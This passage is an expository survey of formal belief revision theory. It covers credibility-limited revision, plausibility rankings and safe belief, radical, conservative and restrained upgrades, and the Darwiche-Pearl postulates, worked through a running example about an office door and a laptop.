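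To revise by a message, the agent finds the lowest upper rank among the states in which the message is true. Of these states, she keeps those whose lower rank is no higher than that. With ordinary intervals, at least one state always remains, so Success and Consistency both hold. But Vacuity can fail. In one of Booth and Varzinczak's examples, an agent who believes "if p, then q" hears that q is false and doesn't conclude that p is false. They give an extra condition that prevents this.

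Biorders go further and allow an interval's upper rank to be below its lower rank. Booth and Varzinczak call such a state dissonant, and it represents something that the agent finds impossible or unstable. The nephew's aunt might rank the four states in their example as follows:

| Lunch with the King | King visited a school | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
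| yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | 3 | 1 |

She initially believes there was neither a lunch nor a visit. If she hears only about the lunch, the earliest upper rank among the lunch states is 1, but their lower ranks are 2 and 3, so no state remains. Booth and Varzinczak call a message with this effect destabilising. If she hears about the lunch and the visit together, only the third row is relevant, and its interval is ordinary, so she accepts both. The dissonant state in the last row prevented her from accepting the claim about lunch alone, and the news of the visit rules that state out.

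The aunt can either accept a destabilising message, which violates Consistency, or discard it, which violates Success. Booth and Varzinczak show that if the biorder is transitive, discarding such messages is equivalent to credibility-limited revision with single-sentence closure replaced by a weaker condition, that if two sentences are credible, so is their disjunction. In the example, if "lunch" is not credible but "lunch and a visit" is, then "lunch and no visit" is not credible.

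Schwind made a similar proposal in 2025, but it is more restrictive about explanations. In an example that Booth and Varzinczak adapt from him, the claim that a man had lunch with the prime minister becomes credible when we hear that the prime minister visited his institute, and incredible again if we also hear that they had dinner together that day. On Schwind's account, no further detail can then restore credibility. Booth and Varzinczak reply that learning that the two men arranged the dinner over lunch should help, and their system allows this.

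Their definitions apply directly when the aunt hears the claim and its explanation together, but they determine less when she hears the two separately. If she first hears that the King visited the school, the rule moves her to the second row, where there was a visit but no lunch. Her new set of beliefs has its own ordering, which the definitions don't link to the old one, so she may or may not accept the lunch when she hears of it.

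### Whichever message comes first

The most damaging objection to plain refusal concerns the order of messages. Suppose Alice is at first unsure about the door but sure about the laptop, so she considers s1 and s2 possible. She then hears two conflicting reports.

| Order of the reports | Belief if she refuses contradictions | Belief if she accepts every report |
|---|---|---|
| "open", then "closed" | open | closed |
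| "closed", then "open" | closed | open |

An agent who rejects information that contradicts her beliefs will keep the first of two conflicting reports. Steiner admits that such agents may accept a falsehood and then reject the truth, but replies that this happens in practice when nobody knows whether a source is reliable.

The order of reports also matters if Alice follows Success, because then the last report wins, so order dependence alone is not enough of an objection to refusal. But following Success lets her correct mistakes, which refusing contradictions prevents. By Steiner's own theorem, no number of later messages could change what she believes about the door. When Bob calls back to say that he was thinking of a different office, she refuses the correction, even though she believed that the door was open only because he had said so. The case for refusal rested on settled beliefs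 being mostly true, and a belief that she picked up an hour ago from one remark is hardly settled.

Defenders of credibility-limited revision can reply that an agent with a threshold still accepts some contradicting reports. If "the door was closed" is not a core belief, Alice accepts both of Bob's reports in turn and ends up believing the correction, while keeping her core belief about the laptop. This answers the objection for ordinary beliefs, but core beliefs remain as hard to correct as before. If the laptop is gone, Alice will refuse every report that says so. Hansson and colleagues define their operation for one set of beliefs at a time and give no rule by which repeated reports could move a sentence into C.

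Garapa (2020), in *Two level credibility-limited revisions*, adds a middle level of credibility. A message at this level makes the agent give up the contrary belief without accepting the message itself. Suppose Alice believes that the door was closed and finds the reports "open" and "closed" only moderately credible. Hearing "open" makes her undecided and hearing "closed" changes nothing, so she ends up undecided in both orders. The drawback is that moderately credible messages can only create doubt. If she had been undecided from the start, neither report would have changed her beliefs.

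These replies also lose the advantage that refusing information requires no ranking of states. Once "the door was open" is credible, Alice has to choose between s2 and s4, unless her core beliefs already exclude one of them. Even if she only becomes undecided about the door, she has to decide which of the two to consider possible alongside s1. The credible set determines whether she changes her mind, but when it leaves more than one state open, something else has to determine what she believes next.

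## The view that new information reorders states by plausibility

On this view, an agent already ranks states from most to least plausible when a credible report arrives, and she uses that ranking to choose among the states the report leaves open. The ranking is useful only if she has not ruled out everything she disbelieves. Van Benthem believes that his train will take him home on time, but he does not strictly know that it won't leave the tracks and fly, as a train does in *Back to the Future Part III*. He finds the flying states less plausible than those in which the train stays on the rails, so if it did take off, he would still have states he considers possible.

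### A ranking of states

A plausibility model for one agent consists of the states she has not ruled out, a ranking of those states, and a record of which basic facts hold in each. If s ≤ t means that s is at least as plausible as t, the ranking must meet two conditions:

- If s ≤ t and t ≤ u, then s ≤ u.
- Every non-empty set of states has most plausible members, meaning members that are at least as plausible as everything else in the set.

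The condition on non-empty sets covers sets of two, so the agent can compare any two states, although she may find them equally plausible. In a finite model, comparability and transitivity together guarantee that every non-empty set has most plausible members. Without the condition on non-empty sets, an infinite model could contain an endless series of states, each more plausible than the one before. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) use the same models in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* but write the symbol the other way round.

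The agent now believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible states, and she still knows φ if φ is true in every state of the model. She believes ψ conditional on φ, written B(ψ|φ), if ψ is true in all the most plausible states where φ is true. If her states became ever more plausible without end, none would be most plausible, and she would believe everything, as the credulous Alice does.

Alice can rank her four states as follows.

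| Place | State | Door | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | closed | inside |
| 2 | s2 | open | inside |
| 3 (tied) | s3 | closed | gone |
| 3 (tied) | s4 | open | gone |

She puts s2 second because forgetting to close a door is a common mistake, whereas laptops seldom disappear. She thinks a colleague with a key could have taken a missing laptop as easily as a passing thief could, so s3 and s4 tie.

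Her beliefs are the same as before, because s1 is her single most plausible state. But she has not ruled out the other three, so she doesn't know that the door was closed. If we keep only the top of the ranking, we get the model in which Bob's report left her with no states.

Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, in a paper in *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, edited by Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), take s < t (s is more plausible than t) to mean only that if Alice learned that the actual state was either s or t, she would believe that it was s. She would believe this firmly, but would still give it up on learning that the state was t after all. They reject reading the ranking as a scale of confidence, whereas other theories attach numbers to states to measure strength of belief.

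### Beliefs that true information cannot overturn

Conditional on "the door was open", Alice believes the laptop is inside, because s2 is more plausible than s4. Conditional on "the laptop is gone", she has no opinion about the door. She knows φ exactly when she believes it under every condition. If φ is true in every state, it is true in the most plausible states that satisfy any given condition. If φ is false in some state, she does not believe it conditional on its being false.

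Robert Stalnaker studied a notion between belief and knowledge, which Baltag and Smets call safe belief. An agent safely believes φ in state s if φ is true in s and in every state at least as plausible as s. Suppose the actual state is s2, in which the door was open and the laptop is inside. Only s1 is more plausible, and the laptop is inside there too, so Alice safely believes that the laptop is inside. No true information about the office can make her give up this belief. Any such information is true in s2, so the most plausible states that fit it are at least as plausible as s2, and the laptop is inside in all of those.

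A true belief may not be safe. Suppose the actual state is s3, where the door was closed but the laptop is gone. Alice correctly believes that the door was closed, but s2, where it was open, is more plausible than s3. If someone truthfully tells her that the door was open or the laptop is gone, the most plausible state that fits is s2, so she wrongly concludes that the door was open. Van Benthem and Smets describe a similar case as misleading someone with the truth.

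Alice cannot tell whether her belief about the door is safe, because it is safe if the actual state is s1 and unsafe if it is s3, and she has the same ranking in both. An agent can therefore lack a safe belief without safely believing that she lacks it, so condition 5 fails for safe belief. However, whenever an agent believes φ, she believes that she safely believes φ.

Safe belief corresponds to a well-known account of knowledge. After Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, philosophers such as Keith Lehrer proposed that knowledge must also withstand further evidence. If only true information counts as evidence, knowledge in this sense is safe belief. If misinformation also counts, the belief must survive every condition, so knowledge is truth in every state.

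Baltag and Smets use the difference to solve the paradox of the perfect believer. Someone who is certain of φ seems to believe that she knows φ. But if knowledge is truth in every state, she knows φ either in every state of the model or in none, so if she believes that she knows φ, she does know it. Together, these claims imply that she knows everything she is certain of, and hence that she is never wrong. The claim that she believes she knows φ is correct if knowledge is safe belief, and the step from believing that she knows to knowing is correct if knowledge is truth in every state. Neither notion of knowledge makes both claims correct, so the paradox disappears.

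Knowledge and safe belief together can also define conditional belief. Writing Eφ for "φ is true in at least one state the agent has not ruled out" and □φ for "the agent safely believes φ", the definition is

B(ψ|φ) ↔ (Eφ → E(φ ∧ □(φ → ψ))).

If the agent has not ruled out φ, there must be a φ-state such that ψ is true in every φ-state at least as plausible as it. Baltag and Smets use this condition to give complete axioms for a logic that covers all these notions, solving an open problem posed by Oliver Board.

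### Taking in Bob's report

Soft information makes some states more plausible without ruling any out. In van Benthem's example, a card player's smile makes it more likely that she holds a trump, but she may not have one. Bob's report is also soft, because Alice trusts him but he could be mistaken.

One way to take in soft information φ is the radical upgrade, which Hans Rott and others call lexicographic revision. It makes all states where φ is true more plausible than all states where φ is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Van Benthem compares this to a revolution that turns an underclass into the upper class. Gentler upgrades move fewer states.

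Upgrading with "the door was open" changes Alice's ranking as follows.

| Place | Before Bob's report | After Bob's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 (closed, inside) | s2 (open, inside) |
| 2 | s2 (open, inside) | s4 (open, gone) |
| 3 | s3 (closed, gone) and s4 (open, gone) | s1 (closed, inside) |
| 4 | | s3 (closed, gone) |

Alice now believes that the door was open and that the laptop is still inside. The AGM postulates allowed her to keep the belief about the laptop, reverse it or suspend judgment. She keeps it because she had already ranked s2 as more plausible than s4.

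Since the upgrade removes no state, she knows the same facts as before. If her office is on the ground floor in all four states, she knew this before Bob spoke and still knows it. She does not come to know that the door was open, because s1 and s3 are still in the model. Her knowledge of her own beliefs does change, since she used to know that she believed the door was closed and now knows that she believes it was open.

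Alice can also accept a correction. When Bob calls back to say he was thinking of a different office, she upgrades with "the door was closed", which gives the order s1, s3, s2, s4. She again believes that the door was closed and the laptop is inside, but her ranking differs from the original because s3 is now above s2. If she learned that one of these two beliefs was wrong, she would now give up the one about the laptop, whereas originally she would have given up the one about the door.

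After a radical upgrade with a fact, every state where the fact is true is more plausible than every state where it is false. Van Benthem and Smets call this strong belief. An agent gives up a strong belief only if she learns something that she knows to be incompatible with it. For instance, if Alice had discovered before Bob's correction that the laptop was gone, she would have moved to s4 and still believed that the door was open. A radical upgrade therefore gives a lot of weight to one remark from Bob. Baltag and Smets compare strong belief to the presumption of innocence that jurors should bring to a trial.

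### Why beliefs stay consistent, and what the agent still refuses

After a radical upgrade with any φ, an agent's beliefs are always consistent:

1. The upgrade removes no state, so the model still contains at least one.
2. Take any non-empty set of states. If φ is true in some of them, the most plausible of these under the old ranking are now the most plausible in the set. If φ is true in none of them, their order has not changed. Either way, the set has most plausible members.
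3. The model as a whole therefore has most plausible states. A contradiction is false in those states, so the agent does not believe it.

The proof works even if φ is false or conflicts with what the agent believes. The upgraded ranking is still transitive, so the result is another plausibility model, and the proof applies again to the next report. Conditions 4 and 5 also hold because the agent has the same ranking in every state of the model. Her beliefs therefore satisfy KD45 after any number of upgrades.

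Alice's beliefs stay consistent even when Bob tells her one of Aucher's crazy formulas, such as "Your door was open, and you believe it was closed". This sentence is true in s2 and s4 when Bob says it, so Alice moves those two states to the top of her plausibility ordering and believes that the door was open. The sentence is then false, because she no longer believes that the door was closed.

An upgrade with φ leaves the ranking unchanged if φ is false in every state of the model, because there are no φ-states to move up. For example, if Alice knows that her office is on the ground floor, Bob's report that it is on the third floor has no effect. The reordering agent thus rejects whatever contradicts her knowledge, just as the skeptical agent rejects whatever contradicts her beliefs.

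The view is close to credibility-limited revision. For beliefs about facts, a radical upgrade is a credibility-limited revision in which the credible states are those the agent has not ruled out and the core beliefs are what she knows. The two differ mostly in how much they let an agent refuse. In a plausibility model, anything the agent refuses to give up must be true, because the actual state is always in the model. If Alice is wrong about the floor and would never change her mind, the model cannot represent her belief, which is neither knowledge nor open to revision. Baltag and Smets exclude such beliefs as dogmatic.

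### Grove's spheres and the AGM postulates

Adam Grove's *Two Modellings for Theory Change* (1988) brought the idea of moving to the most plausible states that fit the new information to the theory of belief revision. Grove adapted the nested spheres that David Lewis had used to analyse conditionals. The innermost sphere contains the states that the agent considers possible, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones. Before Bob's report, Alice's spheres are {s1}, {s1, s2} and the set of all four states.

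To revise by φ, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a φ-state and considers only the φ-states in it possible. The smallest sphere containing a state where the door is open is {s1, s2}, and the door is open only in s2, so Alice considers only s2 possible. If she instead heard that the laptop was gone, she would have to use the largest sphere, and she would consider s3 and s4 possible.

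Spheres and rankings carry the same information, since one state is more plausible than another exactly when some sphere contains the first but not the second. *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* (Baltag, Fiutek and Smets 2014) adds a third equivalent formulation, a function that selects the states to believe in for each piece of information. Grove required a set of states to have most plausible members only if some sentence of the language describes it. Baltag and Smets require this of every non-empty set, so that the definition of a model does not depend on the choice of language.

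Grove proved that the AGM postulates allow exactly the revisions that spheres define. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a version of this result for languages with finitely many basic sentences, in which a state is an assignment of truth values to those sentences.

*Revision of a consistent set of beliefs K satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if there is a total ranking of all states, with exactly the states that fit K at the top, such that K∗φ contains just the sentences true in all the most plausible φ-states.*

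A ranking is total if the agent can compare any two states, and ties are allowed.

One half of the theorem is easy to check. The most plausible φ-states are φ-states, which gives Success. There is at least one of them if φ is not a contradiction, which gives Consistency. If φ is true in some of the most plausible states overall, those are the most plausible φ-states, so revising by φ is the same as adding it, as Inclusion and Vacuity require. If ψ is true in some of the most plausible φ-states, those are the most plausible states where both φ and ψ are true, which gives the postulates about conjunctions.

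For the other half, we have to recover a ranking from an agent's revisions. In a finite language, some sentence is true in exactly the states s and t. We count s as at least as plausible as t if the agent considers s possible after revising by that sentence. Baltag and Smets interpret the ranking by the same hypothetical question.

The postulates about conjunctions make the recovered ranking transitive. Suppose s ≤ t and t ≤ u, and the agent revises by a sentence true only in s, t and u. At least one of the three remains possible. If u remains, so does t, because t ≤ u. If t remains, so does s, because s ≤ t. So s remains in every case. By the same postulates, s also remains when the agent revises by a sentence true only in s and u, so s ≤ u.

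*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* extends the connection to an agent who makes a series of observations. It ranks whole histories of the world instead of single states. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible histories that fit all her observations so far, and her belief changes satisfy the AGM postulates.

The theorem shows that anyone who revises as AGM demands behaves as if she had a plausibility ranking. This weakens the possible objection that plausibility orderings attribute more structure to people than belief requires. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another. If Alice had found s4 more plausible than s2, she would have concluded from Bob's report that her laptop was gone, and still satisfied every postulate.

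The theorem also assumes that the ranking includes every logically possible state. An agent who has ruled some out will violate Success when she hears something true only in those states. The theorem concerns a single revision, so it determines which states become most plausible but not how the agent ranks the others afterward.

### The law for beliefs after an upgrade

Suppose Alice has accepted Bob's report and wonders what she would believe if the laptop turned out to be gone. The answer depends on her new conditional beliefs. Van Benthem points out that the basic AGM postulates concern only plain beliefs, but an agent who will revise again also needs rules for conditional beliefs. His law for radical upgrades provides these rules.

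Let [⇑φ]ψ mean that ψ is true after a radical upgrade with φ. If φ, ψ and α are all plain facts, the law is

[⇑φ]B(ψ|α) ↔ (E(φ ∧ α) ∧ B(ψ|φ ∧ α)) ∨ (¬E(φ ∧ α) ∧ B(ψ|α)).

The proof has two cases. If some state satisfies both φ and α, the upgrade puts all such states above the other α-states without changing the order among them, so the most plausible α-states afterward are the states satisfying both that were most plausible before. If no state satisfies both, φ is false in every α-state, so the upgrade does not change the order of the α-states, and the agent's beliefs conditional on α stay the same.

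This answers Alice's question when φ is Bob's report. The door is open and the laptop is gone in s4, so after the upgrade she believes, conditional on the laptop being gone, what she previously believed conditional on "the door was open and the laptop is gone". If the laptop is gone, then, she would believe that the door was open, whereas before Bob spoke she would have had no opinion. The door was not both open and closed in any state, so conditional on "the door was closed" she still believes that the laptop is inside.

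If ψ or α is about beliefs, the upgrade itself may change whether it is true, so the general law replaces them with [⇑φ]ψ and [⇑φ]α on the right-hand side. Van Benthem and Smets state the law in full. Van Benthem's original version mistakenly omits ¬E(φ ∧ α) on the grounds that propositional logic makes it unnecessary. Alice believed before Bob's report that the door was closed, so without that clause the law would imply that afterward she believes both that it was closed and that it was open.

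For plain beliefs, the law becomes

[⇑φ]Bψ ↔ (Eφ ∧ B(ψ|φ)) ∨ (¬Eφ ∧ Bψ).

Substituting φ for ψ shows exactly when Success holds. Every agent believes φ conditional on φ, and no agent believes a sentence that is false in every state of her model, so the right-hand side reduces to Eφ. So after a radical upgrade with a fact, an agent believes that fact if and only if she had not already ruled it out.

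Like Steiner's laws for messages, this one is not conditional on φ being true. The law for knowledge is [⇑φ]Kψ ↔ K[⇑φ]ψ, since the upgrade removes no state. As with announcements, such laws reduce every sentence about upgrades to one about the agent's present knowledge and conditional beliefs, so an algorithm can decide which sentences of the logic are valid. The reduction needs conditional beliefs because two agents with the same plain beliefs may rank the less plausible states differently and disagree after the same report.

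The ranking would help Alice even if she took Bob's report as hard information. Removing s1 and s3 would leave s2 and s4, and she would believe that the door was open and the laptop is inside. Van Benthem's law for this case is [!φ]Bψ ↔ (φ → B([!φ]ψ|φ)), which differs from the earlier law for announcements only in using a conditional belief. So ranking the states is enough to keep beliefs consistent as long as a report is true. Treating the report as soft lets Alice go back on it later.

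### Ranking events as well as states

Radical upgrade is a rule about one kind of message. Baltag and Smets derive it from a more general rule that uses event models in which each agent ranks the events that may have happened, just as she ranks states. As before, an update pairs each state with each event that can happen in it. They rank the pairs by the event-priority rule, which they call Action-Priority Update:

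(s, e) ≤ (t, f) if and only if e < f, or e and f are equally plausible and s ≤ t.

The agent compares the events first and uses the old ranking of states only to break ties. If there are several agents, each one compares only pairs whose states and events she cannot tell apart, so she can still distinguish any states she could distinguish before.

Two events are enough to model Bob's report. In the first, Bob correctly says that the door was open, which can happen only in states where it was open. In the second, he says the same thing incorrectly, which can happen only in states where it was closed. Alice hears the same words in both events, but because she trusts Bob, she finds the first more plausible.

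| State | Event that can happen there | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Bob is wrong | 1 | 3 |
| s2 | Bob is right | 2 | 1 |
| s3 | Bob is wrong | 3 (tied) | 4 |
| s4 | Bob is right | 3 (tied) | 2 |

The result is again the order s2, s4, s1, s3, and the argument works for any φ. In each state φ is either true or false, so exactly one of the two events can happen there, and the update produces one copy of each state. If φ is true in s and false in t, s goes with the more plausible event and ends up above t, whatever their old ranking. If φ has the same truth value in both, they go with the same event and keep their old order. These two conditions define a radical upgrade. Belardinelli and Zhang use the same pair of events to represent their version of the story, which has no laptop.

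Other event models produce other changes. A single event that can happen only where φ is true again gives a public announcement. If Alice thinks Bob is as likely to be wrong as right, the two events are equally plausible, and she keeps her old ranking of the states. Baltag and Smets regard this as the main advantage of their approach, since one rule can reproduce many policies for revising beliefs by varying what the agent thinks has happened.

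The rule also covers cases in which only some agents receive the information. In Aucher's coin example, Ann ended up with inconsistent beliefs, but ranking events by plausibility prevents this. Suppose she finds it most plausible that nothing happened, and less plausible but still possible that the quizmaster told Bob "heads" or told him "tails". She still believes that Bob doesn't know, but the state in which he learned that it was heads stays in her ranking. When the quizmaster announces that Bob believes it is heads, that state becomes the most plausible, and Ann concludes that Bob found out and that the coin is heads up.

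Van Benthem and Smets point out that giving priority to the latest event means that one signal can make an agent believe φ even if all her earlier evidence was against it. Baltag and Smets reply that the rule does not treat the belief about the event as stronger, because that belief is about what is happening now, while the ranking of states records what the agent thought before. The event then changes that ranking. If Alice doubts Bob, they would say, the event model should not rank Bob being right as more plausible than Bob being wrong.

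This answers the objection only if the agent has already judged the report by the time the rule applies. How plausible she finds it that Bob is right depends on what he tells her. She would trust him more about an open door than about lunch with a king. Her earlier beliefs ought to influence that judgment, but the rule takes her ranking of the events as given.

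## How much of the old ordering should survive

When Bob reported that the door was open, the radical upgrade changed Alice's beliefs and also moved s4, in which the laptop is gone, above s1, the state she had believed in until then. AGM requires only that s2 stand alone at the top of the new ranking, so Alice could order the other three states in any of 13 ways, counting ties.

The choice of new ranking makes no difference if the next message is compatible with her new beliefs, because then she just adds it. But if she learns that the laptop is gone, she has to move to the most plausible state in which it is gone, and AGM doesn't determine which state that is. A theory of repeated revision therefore needs a policy, which is a rule that produces a whole new ranking from the old one and the message.

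### Three policies

Conservative upgrade, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993 under the name "natural revision", moves to the top only the most plausible states where the message is true, and all other states keep their old order. Radical upgrade instead moves all the states where the message is true.

*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer 2006) proposes a policy between the two. Restrained revision also moves the most plausible states where the message is true to the top, but lower down it uses the message only to break ties, putting a state where the message is true ahead of an equally plausible one where it is false. Booth and Meyer point out that an agent can get the same result by first using the message to break all the ties in her ranking and then making a conservative upgrade. On hearing "open", Alice would first split s3 and s4, which gives s1, s2, s4, s3, and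 then move s2 to the top.

The policies agree about what Alice believes right after Bob's report, since all of them put s2 first. Two further messages distinguish them. One is "the laptop is gone", which is true in s3 and s4, and the other is "the door was not open with the laptop inside", which is true in every state except s2. A colleague might phrase the second as "If your door was open, your laptop is gone."

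| Policy | Ranking after "open" | Belief if she then hears "the laptop is gone" | Belief if she then hears "it was not open with the laptop inside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | s2, s1, then s3 and s4 tied | gone, no opinion about the door | closed, inside |
| Restrained | s2, s1, s4, s3 | open, gone | closed, inside |
| Radical | s2, s4, s1, s3 | open, gone | open, gone |

With conservative upgrade, Alice forgets Bob's report when she hears about the laptop, even though the two are unrelated. The other two policies lead her to different beliefs when she hears the colleague's remark. Bob's report, the remark and her old belief that the laptop is inside cannot all be true. After a radical upgrade she gives up the old belief, and after a restrained revision she gives up Bob's report.

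### Darwiche and Pearl's postulates

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates, now usually called C1 to C4, that restrict how a ranking may change. Each concerns an agent who hears α and then β. If the agent satisfies AGM, each postulate is equivalent to a condition on how hearing α changes the ranking.

| | What the agent believes | What happens to the ranking on hearing α |
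|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies α, she believes what she would have believed after β alone. | The states where α is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If β contradicts α, she believes what she would have believed after β alone. | The states where α is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If β alone would have led her to believe α, she believes α. | If a state where α is true was more plausible than one where it is false, it still is. |
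| C4 | If β alone would not have led her to believe that α is false, she does not believe that it is. | If a state where α is true was at least as plausible as one where it is false, it still is. |

C2 shows how the two columns are related. If β contradicts α, β is true only in states where α is false. If those states keep their order, the most plausible β-states stay the same, and so do the beliefs that result from learning β. Conversely, if the order of two such states changed, a message true in only those two would lead to different beliefs.

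C2 also explains why Bob's correction gave Alice back her old beliefs. The correction contradicted his first report, so she believed what she would have believed after the correction alone. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, show that of the four postulates only C2 adds to AGM's protection of old beliefs about facts. Their example is an agent who finds all the states she disbelieves equally implausible, so whenever a message contradicts her beliefs, she gives up everything except the message. She satisfies AGM, C1, C3 and C4. If Alice were like this, Bob's first report would leave her without an opinion about the laptop, and his correction would not restore it.

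The postulates cut Alice's 13 rankings to four. C2 requires s1 to stay above s3, and C4 requires that s4, which was tied with s3, not fall below it. No postulate fixes the order of s1 and s4, because s1 was more plausible than s4 and the report is false at s1. The three policies in the table produce three of the four rankings, and the fourth puts s2 first, ties s1 with s4 and leaves s3 last. Booth and Meyer describe conservative upgrade as the policy that changes the ranking least within these limits, and radical upgrade as the one that changes it most.

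### The red animal

Darwiche and Pearl rejected conservative upgrade because it can discard beliefs that the new evidence has no bearing on. In their example, we see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and as it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then examines it and finds that it is not a bird. We should still believe that it is red, because its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

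Suppose two states are tied as most plausible, a red bird and a bird of another colour, and two are tied below them, a red non-bird and a non-bird of another colour. A conservative agent who sees that the animal is red puts the red bird first and leaves the lower pair tied. If an expert then tells her that the animal is not a bird, she is left with that pair and has no opinion about the colour. Restrained and radical agents rank the red non-bird above the other one after seeing that the animal is red, so they still believe it is red after hearing the expert.

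Conservative upgrade satisfies all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, so the postulates do not exclude the policy that the example was meant to refute. Jin and Thielscher trace the problem to a hidden assumption of dependence. By seeing the colour, the agent should have come to believe that the animal is red even if it is not a bird, but a conservative upgrade gives her this belief only on condition that it is one. They and Booth and Meyer independently proposed the same remedy, which Jin and Thielscher call Independence:

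*If β alone would not have led the agent to believe that α is false, then after hearing α and then β she believes α.*

Independence requires that if a state where α is true was at least as plausible as one where α is false, it becomes strictly more plausible than that state after revision by α. This implies C3 and C4. Booth and Meyer call a policy admissible if it satisfies AGM, C1, C2 and Independence, and if logically equivalent messages always produce the same ranking. Restrained revision and radical upgrade are admissible, but conservative upgrade is not. In the example, Independence requires Alice to rank s4 above s3 after Bob's report, which leaves her three possible rankings instead of four.

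Independence also means that an agent can learn from hearing something she already believes. Suppose that before Bob spoke, a cleaner had told Alice that her door was closed. Her beliefs would have stayed the same, but s3 would have risen above s4. After learning that the laptop was gone, she would still have believed that the door was closed, whereas without the cleaner she would have had no opinion. This seems right, since confirmation ought to make a belief harder to give up.

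Conservative upgrade sometimes gives the better answer. In an example from Liberatore's *Iterated belief revision* (2025), a postman tells a hunter that he saw a red bird in a thicket. If the hunter finds no bird there, he has no reason to keep believing in anything red. The postman described one particular bird, whereas in Darwiche and Pearl's example we saw the animal's colour for ourselves. An agent who receives only the sentence "it is red" can't tell which kind of case she is in.

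### When the latest message should give way

Radical upgrade satisfies Recalcitrance, a much stronger condition than Independence. If β does not contradict α, an agent who hears α and then β still believes α, whatever her earlier ranking was. Booth and Meyer object to this with an example set in a wildlife park. An agent sees that a distant creature is red but cannot tell whether it is a bird. A local man tells her that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer, and she sees that it is not a bird. Under radical upgrade, she keeps the man's remark and concludes that the creature is not red, although she saw that it was. Under restrained revision, she keeps what she saw and drops the remark.

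The man's remark and the news that the creature is not a bird are logically compatible, but given what we saw, each would lead us to reject the other. Booth and Meyer call such messages counteracting. They prove that restrained revision is the only admissible policy under which an agent who hears two counteracting messages always ends up disbelieving the earlier one. Bob's report and the colleague's remark about the laptop counteract, so a restrained Alice gives up Bob's report.

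Darwiche and Pearl had considered this requirement and rejected it. In their example, we first believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. We then get persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. They think we should conclude that both were involved, as a radical agent does. A restrained agent concludes that Mary did it alone. Booth and Meyer reply that this argument assumes recent information should take precedence over earlier information, and that the wildlife park example shows this assumption is unsafe.

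Both examples involve three claims that cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The agent starts out believing one of the claims and then hears the others in turn. She should keep her original belief and drop the first message in the park, but do the reverse in the murder case. Restrained revision gives the right answer only in the park, and radical upgrade only in the murder case. The examples differ in how the agent came by each claim, since she saw the red creature but only presumed that there was a single murderer. A ranking of states doesn't record this difference. Booth and Meyer accept that the best policy depends on the context, and suggest that an agent's state should contain more than a ranking so that it can determine which policy to use.

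### Messages that are only partly wrong

All three policies satisfy C2, so a counterexample to C2 affects all of them. Kern-Isberner (2015), in *Multiple Iterated Belief Revision without Independence*, uses the example of a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Suppose an agent with no opinion about either is told that both are working, and then that the adder is not. The second message gives her no reason to doubt the multiplier. But it contradicts the first, so by C2 she must believe only what she would have believed after hearing the second alone, which leaves her with no opinion about the multiplier.

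The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose Bob had said, "Your door was open, and your laptop is inside." This is true only in s2, so all three policies give her the ranking s2, s1, then s3 and s4 tied. If she later finds that the laptop is gone, she has no opinion about whether the door was open. If Bob had mentioned only the door, she would still believe it was open under the restrained and radical policies. She loses that belief because Bob also told her that the laptop was inside, which she already believed.

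Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that no AGM policy can always satisfy Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom together with even one of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Under this axiom, if an agent's beliefs divide into two parts with no vocabulary in common, a message about one part should not affect her beliefs about the other.

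Alice's case shows how the axiom conflicts with C2. She believes that the door was closed and the laptop is inside, and news that the laptop is gone should not affect her belief about the door. The axiom therefore requires s3 to be above s4, but her original ranking ties them. Suppose she corrects this and then hears Bob say that the door was open and the laptop is inside. She now believes that the door was open, and news about the laptop should not affect this belief either, so s4 must be above s3. But Bob's message is false in both states, so C2 forbids changing their order. For this reason C2 excludes, among others, Mukesh Dalal's method, which ranks states by the number of basic facts on which they differ from what the agent believes.

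One reply is to treat Bob's sentence, or the report about the circuit, as two messages. If agents hear separately that the adder works and that the multiplier works, restrained and radical agents still believe that the multiplier works when they hear that the adder is broken. A conservative agent does so only if she heard about the multiplier first. But the theory doesn't determine whether a sentence counts as one message or two, since "both work" is true in the same states however the agent came to hear it.

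Stalnaker (2009), in *Iterated Belief Revision*, thinks such cases show that general rules like C2 ignore what the agent knows about her sources, and that without such information "little of substance can be said about constraints on iterated belief revision". In his example, two fair coins lie in separate boxes. One witness reports that the first coin is heads, and another that the second is. Two other witnesses, both more reliable, then report tails, one for each coin. Elmer, the most reliable witness, then says that the first coin is heads. The natural conclusion is that the first coin is heads and the second is tails, because Elmer said nothing about the second coin. But if each pair of reports counts as one message, Elmer has contradicted "both tails". C2 then requires the agent to believe what she would have believed without that message, which is that both coins are heads.

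### Including the reports in the states

In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) reply that Stalnaker's story leaves out how the reports are related. They first follow the agent's ranking through a series of radical upgrades. After "both heads" and then "both tails", the state with two heads ranks second, above the two mixed states. So she believes that if the first coin is heads, the second is too, although nobody has told her that the coins are linked.

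They then build a model whose states specify what each witness says as well as how the coins landed. The agent starts with probabilities in which the reports are independent. An early observer is wrong with odds of γ to 1, a later witness with odds of γ² to 1, and Elmer with odds of γ³ to 1, where γ is very small. The model gives these relative odds:

| After hearing from | Both heads | First heads, second tails | First tails, second heads | Both tails |
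|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two observers | 1 | γ | γ | γ² |
| the two better witnesses | γ² | γ | γ | 1 |
| Elmer | γ | 1 | γ³ | γ² |

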